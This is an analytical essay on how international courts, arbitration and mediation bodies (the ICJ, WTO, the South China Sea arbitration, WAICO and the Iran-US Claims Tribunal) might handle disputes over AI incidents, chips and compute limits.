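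The United States has been more cooperative in some trade disputes. In 2003 it lost a WTO case over its steel tariffs, and President Bush lifted them within a month of the appeal ruling. The European Union had been preparing to retaliate against about $2 billion of American exports. But when WTO panels rejected its national security defence of later metal tariffs in December 2022, the United States said it would not let the WTO judge its security. It would presumably say the same about export controls on AI chips.

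### China in court and out of it

The People's Republic of China has never accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction. The government it displaced accepted it by declaration in 1946, but Beijing refused to recognise the declaration after taking over China's UN seat. It usually opts out of treaty clauses that would send disputes to the court, and it has never been a party to a contentious case there. However, a Chinese judge has sat on the bench since 1985, and China has argued in advisory proceedings.

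China consented to arbitration by joining the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, though in 2006 it excluded disputes over maritime boundaries and military activities. The Philippines drafted its 2013 case to avoid those subjects. It asked whether China could claim historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea, and which maritime zones a country could claim around certain rocks and reefs. China said the case was really about sovereignty and boundaries, and refused to take part.

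On 12 July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously that China's claim to historic rights had no legal basis where it exceeded the convention's limits. They also found that China had interfered with Philippine fishing and oil exploration and had severely damaged coral reefs. China declared the ruling void. Browne (2026) recalls in *China's maritime playbook for AI* that China's foreign ministry called it "nothing but a scrap of paper", and describes Chinese ships firing water cannon at Philippine supply boats ten years later.

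The award has still had some influence. China let Filipino fishermen return to the waters around Scarborough Shoal in late 2016, although this followed a political deal with President Rodrigo Duterte and did not last. In 2020 Indonesia, which was not a party to the case, cited the award when it rejected Chinese claims near its waters. Paul Reichler, the American lawyer who represented the Philippines and had earlier represented Nicaragua against the United States, told Browne that China generally still tries to justify its conduct in legal terms because this helps its reputation abroad. That gives other governments an argument to use in negotiations, but the Chinese ships have not left.

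China behaves differently at the WTO, which it joined in 2001. Other members have brought around fifty complaints against it, and it has brought more than twenty of its own. It has usually changed its rules after losing. In 2014 it lost a case over export restrictions on rare earths, minerals used in electronics, and by May 2015 it had removed the quotas and export duties. It complied more slowly with a 2012 ruling on electronic payments, and did not license an American card network to clear domestic payments until 2020.

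Some of China's trade agreements also provide for arbitration. Under its agreement with Serbia, a government that requests talks and gets no reply within ten days can demand a tribunal. China is therefore willing to agree in advance to binding decisions when the subject is trade and it can expect to bring cases as well as defend them.

### Mediation in Hong Kong

For other disputes, China has promoted the International Organization for Mediation, which cannot impose a decision. China and more than thirty other states signed its founding convention on 30 May 2025 in Hong Kong, where it has its headquarters. It opened that October.

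Under the convention's preamble, joining the organisation does not oblige a state to send it any particular dispute. A member government can therefore refuse every request for mediation without breaching the convention.

The organisation could still be useful after an AI incident. A mediator could help two governments agree on compensation and new safeguards without deciding whether either had broken the law, which might have suited Australia and the United States after the Medicare break-in. It would be much less useful if a government denied that the incident had happened.

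### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded an organisation specifically for AI. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The 29 original signatories included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa. The United States, Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea are not on the full list published by the Russian outlet 360. The ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that five more countries signed on 31 July. By November there were 38 signatories.

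The agreement creates only two organs, a Council of the member states and a Secretariat, and no court, according to Magliveras (2026), a law professor who examined its main articles. The organisation covers civilian AI and is meant to share technology, align standards and help countries build their own capacity. Magliveras mentions no procedure for disputes. The agreement may still have a routine clause on disagreements about its meaning, but none of the organisation's listed functions is to judge claims about incidents or compute.

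The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could probably add a mediation service or a list of experts later. It tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough. With 26 of the 38 members present, the minimum for a quorum, 18 votes could carry a decision. Such a vote could not give arbitrators jurisdiction over a member that had not consented to it.

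The funding rules would need attention too. The organisation may accept money from companies if the Council approves and the money does not distort its work. An AI developer could therefore help fund the organisation while it was hearing a complaint about the developer's own agent.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The published decision contains no reservations. Three days later, China's foreign ministry said China was the first to ratify, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to the Russian broadcaster Vesti, and the government's order took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, and it is unclear whether a third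 state has ratified.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) had proposed a stronger body with the same name. It would start with a framework treaty, followed by protocols that added obligations as governments became ready for them, with compliance monitoring and a way to resolve disputes. Members can still negotiate such protocols, but the signatories have started with cooperation and left out enforcement.

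### Who accepts the ICJ now

About 75 of the UN's 193 members have a general declaration in force. Among them, Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council. France withdrew its declaration in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand sued it over nuclear tests. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has ever made one.

Several countries that matter to the supply of AI or chips do accept the court, with exceptions that often reflect an earlier dispute.

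| Country | Role in AI or chips | Accepts general jurisdiction? | Notable exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most leading developers and chip designers | No, ended in 1986 | – |
| China | The other leading group of developers | No | – |
| Britain | Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm | Yes | Disputes with present or former Commonwealth members; some nuclear weapons disputes |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and materials | Yes | Disputes over living resources of the sea, added after it lost the whaling case |
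| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing advanced chips | Yes | Disputes about events more than a century before the case |
| South Korea | Memory chips for AI processors | No | – |

The Netherlands could therefore sue Japan for breaking a promise, made in a treaty between them, to supply chipmaking equipment. Neither could use its declaration against South Korea. Australia could not use Britain's declaration to sue over a break-in by a British company's agent, because both countries belong to the Commonwealth. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, is not a UN member and cannot in practice appear before the court.

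These declarations are also easy to change. Britain can amend or withdraw its declaration with immediate effect, and it requires six months' warning before another state sues it. An AI treaty with its own dispute clause would be more dependable, especially if a member that left was still answerable for what it did before leaving.

### Do losing states obey?

Researchers generally find that most states that lose at the ICJ eventually comply. For her 2004 book *Compliance with Decisions of the International Court of Justice*, Constanze Schulte compared what each of the court's judgments since the 1940s required with what the parties then did. She found few clear refusals to carry out a final judgment. The best known include Iceland's in a 1974 fishing case, Iran's over the American hostages in 1980, and the United States' over Nicaragua.

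Colter Paulson (2004) studied the final judgments since 1987. He counted a state as compliant if it accepted the judgment as final and made a reasonable, good-faith effort to carry out its obligations. Most states met that test, although several were slow or did not fully carry out their obligations. Requiring full performance by a fixed date would give a lower compliance rate for the same cases.

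The answer can also change over time. In 1949 the court ordered Albania to pay Britain about £844,000 for the ships damaged in the Corfu Channel. Albania refused for more than forty years, then agreed in 1992 to pay two million dollars as part of a deal that released Albanian gold held in London. A study done today might therefore record a late settlement where one done in 1990 would have recorded defiance.

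Governments choose which disputes to send to court, and they are more likely to agree to a case when they could live with losing it. A court can therefore have a high rate of compliance without ever hearing the most dangerous disputes, so a high rate does not show that the United States or China would obey a ruling about AI. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued similarly in 1996 that states often keep their treaty promises because they promised little beyond what they would have done anyway.

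Eric Posner and John Yoo (2005) found that states complied with the ICJ more often when both had agreed to bring the particular case than when one relied on a general declaration. They concluded that tribunals work best when the judges depend on the parties, as arbitrators do. Laurence Helfer and Anne-Marie Slaughter disputed this, pointing out that a court with broad jurisdiction receives harder cases, so its lower compliance rate need not be the judges' fault.

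A few states have also obeyed judgments that required them to give up territory they held. Libya had occupied the Aouzou Strip, on its border with Chad, for about twenty years when the court awarded it to Chad in February 1994. Libyan troops left by the end of May. In 2002 the court awarded the oil-rich Bakassi peninsula to Cameroon, which had brought the case under general declarations. Nigeria at first rejected the ruling, but it completed the handover in 2008 after the UN Secretary-General helped negotiate a timetable. In both cases outsiders helped the losing state withdraw, and the withdrawal was easy to verify. A government ordered to delete a secret model would find it harder to prove that it had complied.

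### Enemies who paid each other

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal is good evidence that hostile governments can accept binding decisions. Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and President Jimmy Carter froze about $12 billion in Iranian assets. American companies that had lost contracts or property in Iran's revolution sued Iran in American courts, and some obtained orders against the frozen money.

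The United States and Iran would not negotiate directly, so Algeria carried proposals between them. Under the Algiers Accords of 19 January 1981, Iran released the 52 remaining hostages and the United States unfroze Iranian assets. The United States also ended the lawsuits against Iran in its courts and sent the claims to a new tribunal in The Hague. The accords excluded claims over the seizure of the hostages.

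The tribunal has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six choose the other three from neutral countries. An outside appointing authority fills any seat they cannot agree on. Most cases went to a chamber of three, with one arbitrator from each group, so the neutral member usually held the deciding vote. The full tribunal took disputes between the governments and questions about what the accords meant.

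Private claimants had until 19 January 1982 to file, and the tribunal registered nearly 4,000 cases, about 2,800 of them for less than $250,000. Hearing these small claims one by one would have taken decades, so in 1990 Iran agreed to pay $105 million to settle them together, and an American commission divided the money among the claimants.

The larger awards depended on an unusual security account at a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, where the two governments put $1 billion of Iran's money as the United States returned the frozen assets. The account paid awards to American claimants directly, so they did not need to search for Iranian property or ask its government for the money. Iran had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

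Iran replenished the account for about a decade, partly with oil revenue. After late 1992 it let the balance stay below the minimum, and in 2000 the tribunal found that Iran had broken its obligation. By then most of the private claims were over. American companies and individuals have received more than $2.5 billion through the tribunal.

Iranian winners had no such fund and had to enforce their awards against American companies in ordinary courts. In 1992 a US appeals court refused to enforce one because the company, Avco, had not had a fair chance to present its evidence. Iran complained to the tribunal, which held in 1998 that the United States was responsible for failing to ensure that the award was enforced.

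In September 1984, two of the tribunal's Iranian arbitrators physically attacked a Swedish colleague, Nils Mangård, whom they accused of bias. The tribunal suspended its hearings until Iran replaced both men. In January 2016, the United States agreed to pay Iran $1.7 billion, including interest, to settle a claim over money the Shah's government had paid for American weapons. The two governments were still arguing over other claims before the tribunal in the mid-2020s.

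### What made the bargain possible

Iran held the hostages and the United States held the money, so each government could immediately give the other something it badly wanted. Both also knew roughly what they were accepting, because the events were in the past, the private claims had a filing deadline, and Iran's likely losses were large but bearable. The accords excluded the hostages' own claims, which Iran would have found hardest to answer before foreign judges.

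The account set aside money for awards before anyone knew who would win. This is the feature most worth copying for AI, but an AI treaty would have to create the fund from nothing. In the Medicare dispute, for example, Australia holds no American assets that it could offer to release. Instead, large developers could each pay a deposit and top it up after each award. A tribunal would use each developer's deposit to compensate the victims of its agents. Governments might accept this more readily than unlimited liability, because they could cap the amount.

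Neither state had to let the tribunal control its future behaviour. When Iran lost a claim over a seized factory, it had to pay compensation but did not have to change how it ran its armed forces. A country would concede much more by obeying a ruling to stop training its most capable model, and no amount of money held in a Dutch bank could guarantee that it obeyed.

Export controls might offer a closer AI parallel. Suppose Chinese companies had paid American suppliers for chips that a new rule then blocked, and China had seized American-owned equipment in response. Each government would hold something that the other's companies wanted back. A claims tribunal could order refunds and value the equipment without deciding whether the export controls were lawful.

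### A body without Washington and Beijing

There is a strong case that an AI tribunal would be pointless for compute limits unless both the United States and China joined. If they stayed outside, their developers could train models of any size while the members restricted themselves. A member that suspected a secret training run in either country could not sue, and even if it could, a ruling in its favour would carry no more force than the South China Sea award did.

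Both powers can also punish people who try to hold them to account. In 2025 the United States sanctioned judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for war crimes. Neither the United States nor China has joined the court. An AI tribunal that depended on American cloud services could find it hard even to store its files if it angered the US government.

One argument for starting without the United States and China is that the chip suppliers could put some pressure on developers everywhere. A treaty among the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could require each to withhold equipment or memory from any buyer that refused inspections, and a tribunal could decide whether a member had broken that promise. But Browne describes an American-led alliance, "Pax Silica", that already aims to secure the supply of chips and minerals. Its members would be reluctant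 to enforce rules against the United States, their main partner, and Washington could respond by restricting the American components that ASML relies on.

It is easier to bring companies to arbitration than their governments. Australia could require any AI developer that sells to its public agencies to accept arbitration over break-ins by the developer's AI agents. OpenAI could agree to this even though the United States has accepted no tribunal for such claims, and American courts could then enforce an award under the New York Convention. If a group of countries adopted the same requirement, few developers would want to lose access to their combined market. The requirement would not cover developers that sold nothing to those countries' public agencies, and a government could not use it to prove that a company's home state had been careless.

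Supporters also hope that a smaller body would write rules that the leading powers later adopt, but the evidence is mixed. The United States has never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, but it accepts most of its rules as customary law and cites the South China Sea award against China. According to the Völkerrechtsblog post, the EU's data protection law changed practice far beyond Europe because companies wanted access to the European market, but the EU's AI Act has not yet had the same influence. Rules seem to spread when outsiders gain something by following them.

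A body without the United States and China would therefore do little to control the largest training runs, but it could still hear claims against companies and disputes among its own members, and it would have to earn its reputation on those cases. Browne sees no prospect of an arms-control agreement on powerful models between Washington and Beijing, because China would regard one as an attempt to contain it. Reichler is encouraged by the growing number of cases that small and medium-sized states are bringing to international courts.
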